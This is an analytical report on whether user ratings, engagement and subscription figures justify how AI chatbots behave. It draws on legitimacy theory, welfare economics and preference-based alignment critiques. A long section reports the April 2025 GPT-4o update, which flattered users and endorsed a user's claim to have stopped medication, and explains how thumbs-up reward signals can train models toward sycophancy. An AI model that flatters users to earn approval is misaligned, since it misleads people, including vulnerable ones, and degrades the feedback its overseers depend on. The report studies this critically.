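# User satisfaction and usage metrics as evidence that AI behavior is legitimate

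## What do the metrics record, and what would they have to prove?

Companies that run AI chatbots judge them in large part by what users do and say. They collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, ask people which of two answers they prefer, log how often users return, and publish how many users they have. People also use these figures to defend the systems. The simplest version of the argument is that hundreds of millions of people come back every week and rate the answers well, so the system must be behaving as it should.

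Companies seldom state the whole argument, but parts of it are easy to find. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In its summary of a study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI treats growth in both work and private use as a sign that the product is "a driver of value for consumers in daily life". Both passages infer usefulness from use without mentioning legitimacy. Concluding that OpenAI is entitled to decide how ChatGPT behaves would require further argument.

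### Four kinds of figure

A click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer records one person's judgment of that answer at that moment. These ratings are easy to collect and often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But clicking is voluntary, so the ratings leave out everyone who read the answer and didn't click, whether they were content, bored or annoyed. The ratings also miss consequences that appear after the click. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's tax advice and follows it may not hear from the tax office until a year later.

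A pairwise preference records which of two answers to the same prompt a user or a paid rater thinks is better. People don't need to share a scale, which helps because one person may call an answer "good" that another calls "fair". The result is only relative, so one answer wins even if both contain the same mistake. The data leave out people who dismiss the question. When the raters are paid, the data also leave out the users themselves, because a rater is judging an answer to somebody else's problem.

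Engagement (messages, minutes, sessions) and retention (the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month) come straight from server logs, so they include users who never answer a survey. But the logs don't record people's reasons. Twenty messages may be an absorbing conversation or a series of failed attempts to get a usable answer. An employee whose firm requires the tool leaves the same record as an enthusiast. The logs also don't explain why people quit, and they leave out anyone who never started. OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. That is a better target, but no log records it directly, so the company has to infer it or ask users.

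User numbers and payment are the metrics that newspapers report. By late September 2026 OpenAI was claiming 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The comparison with Google depends heavily on definitions. OpenAI reportedly counted every question that triggers a web search, so one conversation could yield several "searches", and it did not disclose which Google figure, period or region it used.

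A paid subscription looks like stronger evidence than a free visit if the user bears the cost. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays Bloomberg, puts paying subscribers above 100 million in December 2026, or about one for every twelve weekly users. That total combines consumer subscriptions with business ones, which employers pay for rather than the employees who use them, and OpenAI gave no split.

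All of these figures leave out people who are affected by a chatbot but don't use it. A teacher who marks an essay written with a chatbot, or a landlord who receives a letter written with one, has no way to rate the chatbot's response.

Developers combine several of these metrics in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares their ratings and use. OpenAI described its procedure after it withdrew an over-flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The company gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Before that, it runs standard test sets and safety evaluations, and staff try the model themselves to get a feel for it. At least as OpenAI describes it, then, user metrics are one kind of evidence among several.

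### When the measure becomes part of the training

Ratings can also shape the next system that people will rate. As OpenAI describes the process, developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and tune it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI considers whether users like the answers, along with correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models ought to behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights determine what sort of behavior the training produces.

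No team of people could score every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore often train a second model, the preference model, on a stock of human comparisons and let it do the scoring. In the usual formulation each answer *A* has a score *r(A)*, and the chance that a person prefers *A* to *B* is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Raters who only compare answers cannot record that all of them were bad. If raters tend to favor a confident tone or a bit of agreement,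 the scores will reward those along with accuracy. The approach is older than ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* dates OpenAI's research on tuning GPT-2 with human preferences to September 2019.

The popular version of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Good ratings and good answers go together at first, because giving a good answer is a common way to earn a good rating. But training reinforces whatever raises the rating, which will include some changes that don't improve the answer, so the correlation may not hold for the trained system's answers. A 90% approval rate for a system whose developers trained it on approval is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate for a system they trained on something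 else. How much weaker is an empirical question, and it depends on how hard the developers optimized for approval.

### What "legitimate" means

Legitimacy is what makes it rightful for someone to decide how a system treats people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes it from people's belief that an arrangement is rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, calling a regime legitimate if the people under it have faith in it. Used normatively, the word refers to a standard of justification that power may fail to meet however many people believe in it. Surveys can measure the belief, which this report calls perceived legitimacy.

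According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Beetham holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified by people's own beliefs about what justifies power. Their beliefs therefore matter a great deal on his view, but believing that a ruler is legitimate doesn't make the ruler legitimate. Usage figures don't even show that users hold that belief about a chatbot, because someone who clicks thumbs-up on a recipe hasn't answered a question about who should decide how the chatbot behaves.

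The standard terms for the grounds of legitimacy come from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and the debate about the European Union. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) distinguishes input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy rests on institutions that make government responsive to what the governed want ("government by the people"). Output legitimacy rests on policies that effectively solve their common problems ("government for the people"). The Union was hard to defend on the first ground because its voters control it only weakly and indirectly. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026), a paper about governments that use AI, describes output legitimacy as a counter-argument to the Union's critics, since success in building a common market, for example, could itself be a source of legitimacy.

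An AI company is in a similar but more extreme position. No one elected it, and it can hardly claim that users wrote its rules. But it can point to results, and the results it has the most of are usage figures.

Scharpf's arguments for input legitimacy rest on institutions that *ensure* responsiveness, above all elections in which the governed can remove those who govern. A thumbs-up does express a preference, and a chatbot company that trains on thumbs-ups is responding to its users, but the company still decides which signals to count and how heavily. OpenAI itself calls it "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

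Output arguments have some support in philosophy. Under Joseph Raz's "service conception", as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by judging for themselves. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people care mainly about results. Engel reports a laboratory study in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to one of ten organizations. They could pay to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence a vote gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most also believed, correctly, that other people would pick recipients they found acceptable. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants wanted a say mainly so that the money would go where they wanted.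 The participants were mostly students deciding about small donations, so the result is at best suggestive for larger questions.

Even so, usage figures can't easily establish output legitimacy. Raz's test concerns people's reasons, so an authority that misleads someone does them no service, even if they are content. *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest* (Steffek, 2015) distinguishes output legitimacy from effectiveness because results must serve the public interest, which includes protecting human rights and keeping powerful factions in check. Steffek also warns of paternalism when officials act on interests they assume people have and never engage with the interests people state. A company that infers its users' wishes from server logs runs some of that risk, although the logs at least record something users did.

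Scharpf argues that in national democracies, good performance on one dimension cannot fully make up for a deficit on the other. He also thinks that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, so rules that do little harm need only weak arguments. That seems right for chatbots as well. ChatGPT's use of emoji needs little justification. But according to The Free Press Journal, an OpenAI product lead told a journalist that users have started asking it about finance and health, and OpenAI says that people now turn to it for deeply personal advice.

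For Scharpf (2009), shared beliefs in legitimacy matter because they lead people to comply voluntarily with decisions they did not want. Good ratings come from people who liked what they got, so they also leave out the people who matter most for legitimacy, those who disliked it.

### The four inferences

A defender who cites these metrics as evidence of legitimacy has to make three inferences: that the figures measure satisfaction, that what satisfies people is also good for them, and that an AI that serves its users well is behaving legitimately. A defender can also argue that continued use shows acceptance, because people who keep using a system have in some sense agreed to it. Any of these inferences can fail even if the others hold.

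Suppose 50 of an AI system's 1,000 users click a rating button, and 45 of those click thumbs-up. The company reports 90% approval, but the other 950 users found the advice useless and closed the window. The 45 satisfied users did get sound advice, so satisfaction is a fair guide to benefit in this case. The mistake is inferring from the 90% figure that most users were satisfied.

Now suppose that all 1,000 are pleased, and the ratings reflect this accurately. They are pleased because the chatbot tells them that their spending is under control, but it isn't, and they sink further into debt. It would be wrong to infer from their satisfaction that the chatbot serves their interests, and no improvement in how the ratings are collected would reveal the error.

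In another version, the advice is good and people like it. The company then begins to train new models on their conversations. This does them no harm, but they object. They stay because the app holds three years of their records and offers no way to export them, so retention doesn't change. Their continued use doesn't show that they accept the new practice.

Finally, even if users are pleased, better off and free to leave whenever they like, it remains an open question whether the company had the right to decide alone when the chatbot should tell someone to stop paying a creditor. Neither the users nor the creditors, many of whom have never opened the app, had a say in that rule or can contest it.

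## Why take satisfaction or use as evidence that people are well served?

When people choose something, keep choosing it and say they like it, it usually does them some good. Much of applied economics relies on that assumption, and defenders of chatbots can draw on several old arguments for it. A chatbot could still reassure someone into debt, but such cases may be uncommon.

### The case for trusting users' choices

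In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from what they buy, without asking them or speculating about their satisfaction. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets and takes the first, she reveals that she prefers it. The theory requires only that she choose consistently, so she shouldn't take the second basket on another day when she can still afford the first.

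Samuelson's theory is about behavior, and it doesn't imply that the first basket is better for her. Welfare economists add that claim. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (Hausman, 2012) quotes and rejects a strong version of it, that one policy is better for a person than another if and only if the person would choose it. On this view, someone who asks the chatbot again when she could search the web or phone a friend has shown that the chatbot is better for her.

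Consumer sovereignty is the related doctrine that consumers' choices should determine what firms produce. Under this doctrine, a developer who tunes an assistant toward the answers users reward is like a baker who makes more of the loaf that sells out. The argument works best where customers can compare products, and many chatbot users can. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that US users were using an average of 2.6 different AI products, although that doesn't show how easily they could leave any one of them.

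John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A tenant who asks for a firmer letter to her landlord knows how he reacted to the last one and whether she can afford to move. The developer has only a few lines of text about her situation, and a regulator has even less.

Mill also argued that a person's own good does not entitle others to coerce them. A company that overrides its users' ratings because it thinks it knows what they need treats adults like children, and its view of their needs may be wrong or self-serving. This is a serious objection to ignoring users, but it concerns who should decide, and people can have every right to choose an answer that is bad for them. Only the argument from knowledge gives a reason to think their choices are good for them.

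### What people do with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, provides the most detailed evidence on use. Six of its seven authors list an OpenAI affiliation. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each and had language models classify it, so no person read the messages. The sample covers logged-in adults on consumer plans. It excludes people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training or whose accounts were no longer active, which probably removes some dissatisfied users.

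Most uses are mundane. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, makes up about 29% of messages, and writing and looking up information make up about 24% each. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied. This helps the affirmative case, because the person who wrote an email can usually tell whether the new version is better. Only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, but at the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, that comes to about 50 million a day.

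The study also estimates how well the conversations went. A classifier labels each interaction good, bad or unknown based on whether the user sounds satisfied in their next message, if there is one. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. It was highest, at more than 7, for self-expression, which includes chitchat, role play and talk about relationships.

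The ratios may differ because ChatGPT is better at conversation than at code, but they could also differ because some failures are easier to notice. A user finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, but has no comparable test for a comforting reply.

The measure itself is weak. Chatterji and colleagues checked it against human judgments of 149 messages using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The classifier scored 0.14 against the most common human label, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.27. The human judges agreed with one another about satisfaction only slightly better, at 0.20. The classifier that decides whether a message is about work scored 0.83. These results suggest that satisfaction is hard to infer from transcripts, but they also give Mill some support, because outsiders could barely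 tell from the text whether the user was pleased, let alone whether the answer had helped.

The classifier was also compared with user ratings of about 60,000 answers, 86% of which were thumbs-up. After a thumbs-down, the classifier labeled the user's next message good about as often as bad. It therefore seems to do worst with dissatisfied users, the ones a company would most want to detect.

Evidence of benefit also comes from outside OpenAI. In a 2026 study of internet browsing, Blank, Schubert and Zhang found productivity gains from using AI at home, according to a summary in UCLA Anderson Review. They expect household use to account for a substantial share of AI's economic impact.

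### What users would accept to go without

Since most people pay nothing for chatbots, sales figures say little about what the tools are worth to them. Economists instead try to estimate consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each respondent saw a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the chance that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars is

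P(accept *p*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*)).

The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, which equals e^(−α/β). The mean is the share of users who would refuse each amount, added up from $0 to $500. The annual total is the mean multiplied by the number of adult users and by twelve months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
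| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. In a later update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

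This is probably the best single piece of evidence that people benefit from chatbots. The estimated surplus for the United States is many times the paper's figure for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, $14.2 billion. The study also suggests that usage is some evidence of value, because the median valuation of regular users was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, the largest difference the researchers found.

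However, the total depends heavily on a minority. About 12% refused even $500, and counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. If every user had valued the tools at the median, the March 2026 total would have been about $16 billion. That figure is a better guide to the typical user, but not a better estimate of the total, since large valuations count as much as small ones.

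The answers are also hypothetical, because nobody had to go a month without AI. And someone might demand a high price to give up a chatbot because they have become dependent on it or have lost the skill it replaced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" and loss of expertise among the effects their study doesn't count, and say it is not a full welfare analysis.

The $172 billion estimate is good evidence that chatbots are worth having, but it can't show how they should behave. Even if it were exactly right, it would measure the value of having AI tools compared with having none. The survey asked about all AI tools together, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A person can get $100 a month of value from an assistant that flatters her and still be better off with a candid version.

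### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, think that economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare, even if people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. A thermometer reading is similarly reliable evidence of a fever if the thermometer works. They agree that welfare does not consist in getting what one prefers, since people can have false beliefs and can care about things other than themselves.

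The account therefore needs conditions under which the instrument works. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three:

1. The person has true beliefs about the available alternatives.
2. The person is a competent judge of what is good for them.
3. The person is choosing with their own good in mind.

His examples show how each condition can fail. Someone who doesn't know that a drink contains arsenic may choose to drink it. Someone in a fragile emotional state may misjudge what would be good for her even if she knows the facts. A mildly hungry person may give his sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing that he will stay hungry. The third condition can also fail through weakness of will, as when a smoker keeps smoking even though she knows she would be better off if she quit.

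An economist without a theory of welfare needs another way to tell whether people are competent judges of it. Hausman relies on platitudes, for example that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. As Hersch reads him, the platitudes help identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and economists can then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude settles which option is better.

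Hersch objects that the same reasoning supports other measures just as well. Platitudes also suggest that life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy indicate welfare, and Hausman and McPherson's account gives no reason to favor choices when the measures disagree. If students rate a tutoring chatbot more and more highly while their exam results fall, for example, the account allows both figures as evidence but provides no basis for trusting one over the other. Sarch (2015) similarly objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence available.

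These objections seem right, but the account is still useful for judging ratings. It replaces a general dispute about whether users know best with questions about a particular kind of request, and some of those questions can be answered.

### Commitment, constraint and adaptation

Amartya Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) attacked the assumption that people's choices reveal their own interests. If a stranger's suffering upsets me, I may help him out of what Sen called sympathy and feel better, so my choice still reflects my own welfare. But I may also help him out of what Sen called commitment, even though I expect to end up worse off than if I had walked past. Both motives must be common among chatbot users. A teacher who spends her evenings using a chatbot to write individual comments for thirty pupils is a heavy user, but the benefit may go to the pupils. Another person may give up an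 assistant that served her well because she objects to the company's conduct, and the company will record a lost user.

Choices also depend on the options people have. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer and asks a chatbot about his eviction has shown, at most, that he expects the chatbot to be better than nothing. If he is right, the developer can fairly claim to have helped him, but the advice may still not be good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) makes the same point about training data, which records what people did but not whether their circumstances kept them from acting on their values.

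Adaptive preferences are a harder problem, because the person may sincerely report being satisfied. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argued that people adjust their wants to what they can get without noticing. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who did not complain of severe deprivation because they had never known or expected anything else. She concluded that their contentment was poor evidence that they were doing well. In a much milder way, someone who has never had a patient teacher may be delighted with a mediocre chatbot tutor, and someone who has checked a chatbot's invented citations for two years may stop thinking of them as a fault.

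A chatbot can also change what its users want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change over time and that people form them partly through interaction. After making a choice, for example, people often value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less. Wording can matter too, since people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A later version of the paper (2026) argues that satisfied preferences cannot show whether a system respects people's agency or wins compliance by shaping what they want.

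A chatbot's influence on a preference isn't enough reason to discount that preference. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and nobody distrusts a student's love of chess just because a teacher encouraged it. Discounting the preference would require knowing how the influence worked and whether the user would endorse it on reflection, and neither ratings nor usage logs record that.

### The critique of preference-based alignment

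These problems are practical for AI developers, who use preferences to train systems as well as to judge them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes what it calls the preferentist approach, which holds that an AI system is aligned with a person if it does as much as possible to satisfy that person's preferences.

AI researchers commonly assume that people choose an option *c* with a probability proportional to e^(βU(c)), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably they choose what they value. The formula for preference models is the two-option case with β set to 1. This model allows only for random mistakes, such as occasionally misreading a question, which largely cancel out over enough choices. But people also make systematic mistakes. If most raters take confidence for accuracy, for example,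 that error remains however many ratings a company collects.

A second objection is that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and a ranking of two answers doesn't preserve those reasons. Some options are also hard to rank. In two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, which Li summarizes, about half of the participants chose in ways inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. A button that offers only up or down records a definite answer even when the person has no clear preference.

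Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preference data works reasonably well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving math homework, where people know how to trade price against quality or speed against comfort. They are concerned about general assistants that help someone over months or years, while the person's wants change. One proposed remedy is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more. That corrects for ignorance, but it doesn't help when a person's values have changed, since neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

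They also point out that preferences can be answers to different questions. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. This is decent evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that they think the model ought to generate such stories, all things considered. Paid raters often get a specific question, such as which answer is more truthful or less harmful. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer doesn't specify a question, so a click could mean "this is correct", "this is what I asked for" or "that was kind".

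Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A good assistant, they suggest, would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user while making them better informed, and respect other people's interests. They acknowledge that they can't say definitively what the standards should be. Ratings could still be useful under this proposal, because a developer would need evidence of whether an assistant meets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe elicited preferences as information about what people care about, which is close to Hausman and McPherson's position.

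### One thumbs-up, two kinds of question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script that will rename 2,000 holiday photos by date. She runs it, looks through the folder and clicks thumbs-up. All three conditions hold fairly well, because she has seen the result, she knows what she wanted the names to look like, and the photos are hers. Adaptation is unlikely to distort her judgment, since few people learn to be content with a script that crashes. Her click is strong evidence about what she could check, but weak evidence about other problems, such as whether the script silently overwrote some photos taken in the same second.

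The same user later describes three weeks of quarrels with her partner and asks whether she should leave. The chatbot replies that she deserves better and that leaving would be an act of self-respect, and she clicks thumbs-up again.

This time she doesn't know how either choice would turn out, and she will only ever see the outcome of one. She is upset, so she may be a worse judge than usual. She may also be thinking of her partner or their children, so even a wise choice may not be the best one for her. If she leaves, she may come to approve of the decision because she made it, so asking her again in a year won't fully solve the problem. Mill is still right that she knows her relationship better than any developer does. But she clicked before acting on the advice, and her click may show little more than that she found the reply comforting. Experiments could test whether people in her position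 tend to reward flattery.

A thumbs-up is stronger evidence of a good answer when users can tell good answers from bad. In an example with invented numbers, each answer is as likely to serve a user well as badly. If users approve of 90% of good scripts and 10% of bad ones, a thumbs-up raises the chance that a script is good from 50% to 90%. If they approve of 80% of good relationship advice and 70% of bad, a thumbs-up raises the chance that the advice is good from 50% to about 53%.

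The difference also appears in an A/B test. If a new model raises the share of good scripts from 50% to 60%, approval rises from 50% to 58%. The same improvement in relationship advice raises approval only from 75% to 76%, and a slightly warmer tone could produce that increase without improving the advice.

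## What did the GPT-4o update of April 2025 show?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that users had liked in trials. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw it because it flattered people. OpenAI published two posts explaining what happened. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later gave a fuller account, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

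### From trial to rollback

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and the spring of 2025. For the April update, engineers built many versions and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested those on some users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

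A team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the model "slightly off" but worried more about its tone and style, and no one explicitly raised sycophancy in hands-on testing. Overruling people who had identified the sycophancy would be harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease, especially since OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

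OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's other tests gave good results, so the company had to choose between those results and the judgment of a few testers. It says it launched the update because users who had tried the model responded positively.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT's reply began "I'm proud of you". Users reported these exchanges themselves,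 and some users were probably trying to provoke the ridiculous answers they got.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### How the thumbs-ups got into the model

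OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second post, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simplified example shows how that could happen. Suppose that the primary signal and the user-feedback signal each score answers out of 10. A candid answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from user feedback, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight on user feedback, the total reward for an answer is

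R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × feedback score.

| Weight on user feedback (*w*) | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Training favors the candid answer until *w* passes one third, and then it favors the flattering one, even though each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. If *w* starts at 0.1 and two separate changes each add 0.2, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. This would fit OpenAI's report that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. The real update also included memory improvements and fresher data, which are not weights in a sum, so the example covers only part of what may have gone wrong.

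OpenAI also looked at thumbs ratings in the A/B test, but these weren't an independent check because the model had been trained to earn them. Daily return was a more independent measure, since neither post mentions it as a training signal, but it favored HH too. Measuring daily return as well as ratings doesn't help much if flattery both pleases people and brings them back.

It is not certain that the thumbs data was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The employees who spoke to the Times were more definite, saying that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law. In its posts, OpenAI does not report running the cleanest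 test, which would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change was to the rules for launching a model. OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing this based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH.

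OpenAI also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and improve its standard tests and A/B tests more generally;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by staff;
- sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly;
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click because some people will have had time to find out whether the advice worked, but people can stay satisfied with some bad advice for years.

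The new launch rule is more promising because good ratings are no longer enough to release a model. It relies instead on the judgment of OpenAI's staff, which was better than the ratings in this case, but outsiders can't check it. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Which users were right?

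A defender of user feedback can point out that users' complaints exposed the problem within two days of the full release, after the trial had missed it. On this view, the A/B test used the wrong signals, which is roughly what OpenAI said, and the remedy is to collect better feedback from more people.

The complaints differed from the trial in more than the number of people involved. Someone comparing two answers in a trial picks the one they like better, often on a subject that matters to them. The people who posted screenshots of the soggy cereal cafe were asking whether a chatbot should talk like that at all. They could also see one another's screenshots, and a compliment that seems fair when you receive it seems less so once you learn that everyone else got similar praise.

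OpenAI has not published the size of the trial, how long it ran, how far ahead HH was, or whether HH's average ratings fell after the launch. If they fell, the trial was probably too short or its sample unrepresentative, and a longer one might have caught the problem. If they stayed high, OpenAI withdrew a model that most of its users liked, because a vocal minority and its own staff thought it was behaving badly. I think that would have been the right decision, but it would be hard to justify on the basis of user satisfaction.

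OpenAI said that users once again had a version with "more balanced" behavior. That version, a late March update known internally as GG, was presumably more balanced than HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too "sycophant-y". OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in math, science and coding, and GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

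The investigation describes no public revolt against GG like the one against HH. In March, Altman and other executives had instead been receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Complaints may therefore be a good way to catch a sudden, ridiculous change but a poor way to catch a milder one, because the people most affected by the milder version were writing to praise it.

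Averages can also hide harm when it is rare. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not show that ChatGPT caused any of them. Suppose that 70 of the 100,000 users in a trial show such signs, and that a new version doubles the number to 140. Even if all 70 additional people switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slightly friendlier greeting could win enough approval from other users to offset that. The drop could be even smaller, because someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe to him may well click thumbs-up.

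The April case shows that good ratings and high return rates aren't enough to establish that a model behaves well. But one withdrawn update, or two if GG counts, is too small a sample to show how often these metrics mislead. Controlled experiments are a better way to find out whether people reward flattery in general.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that there was no transition period. When an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5.

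GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and the child-safety organization Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

On 8 August, about a day after the switch, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In his post, which Willison reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide for how long. Four days later he promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he also admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

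The protesters had different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who mourned a model that had felt like a friend. Others missed its competence, including an English-speaking user in the same paper who complained that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

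In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), researchers coded 1,482 posts from the campaign, of which only 611 fitted any of their ten codes. About 27% of all the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One of the practical users called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business", and some had put a lot of effort into fitting the model to their work.

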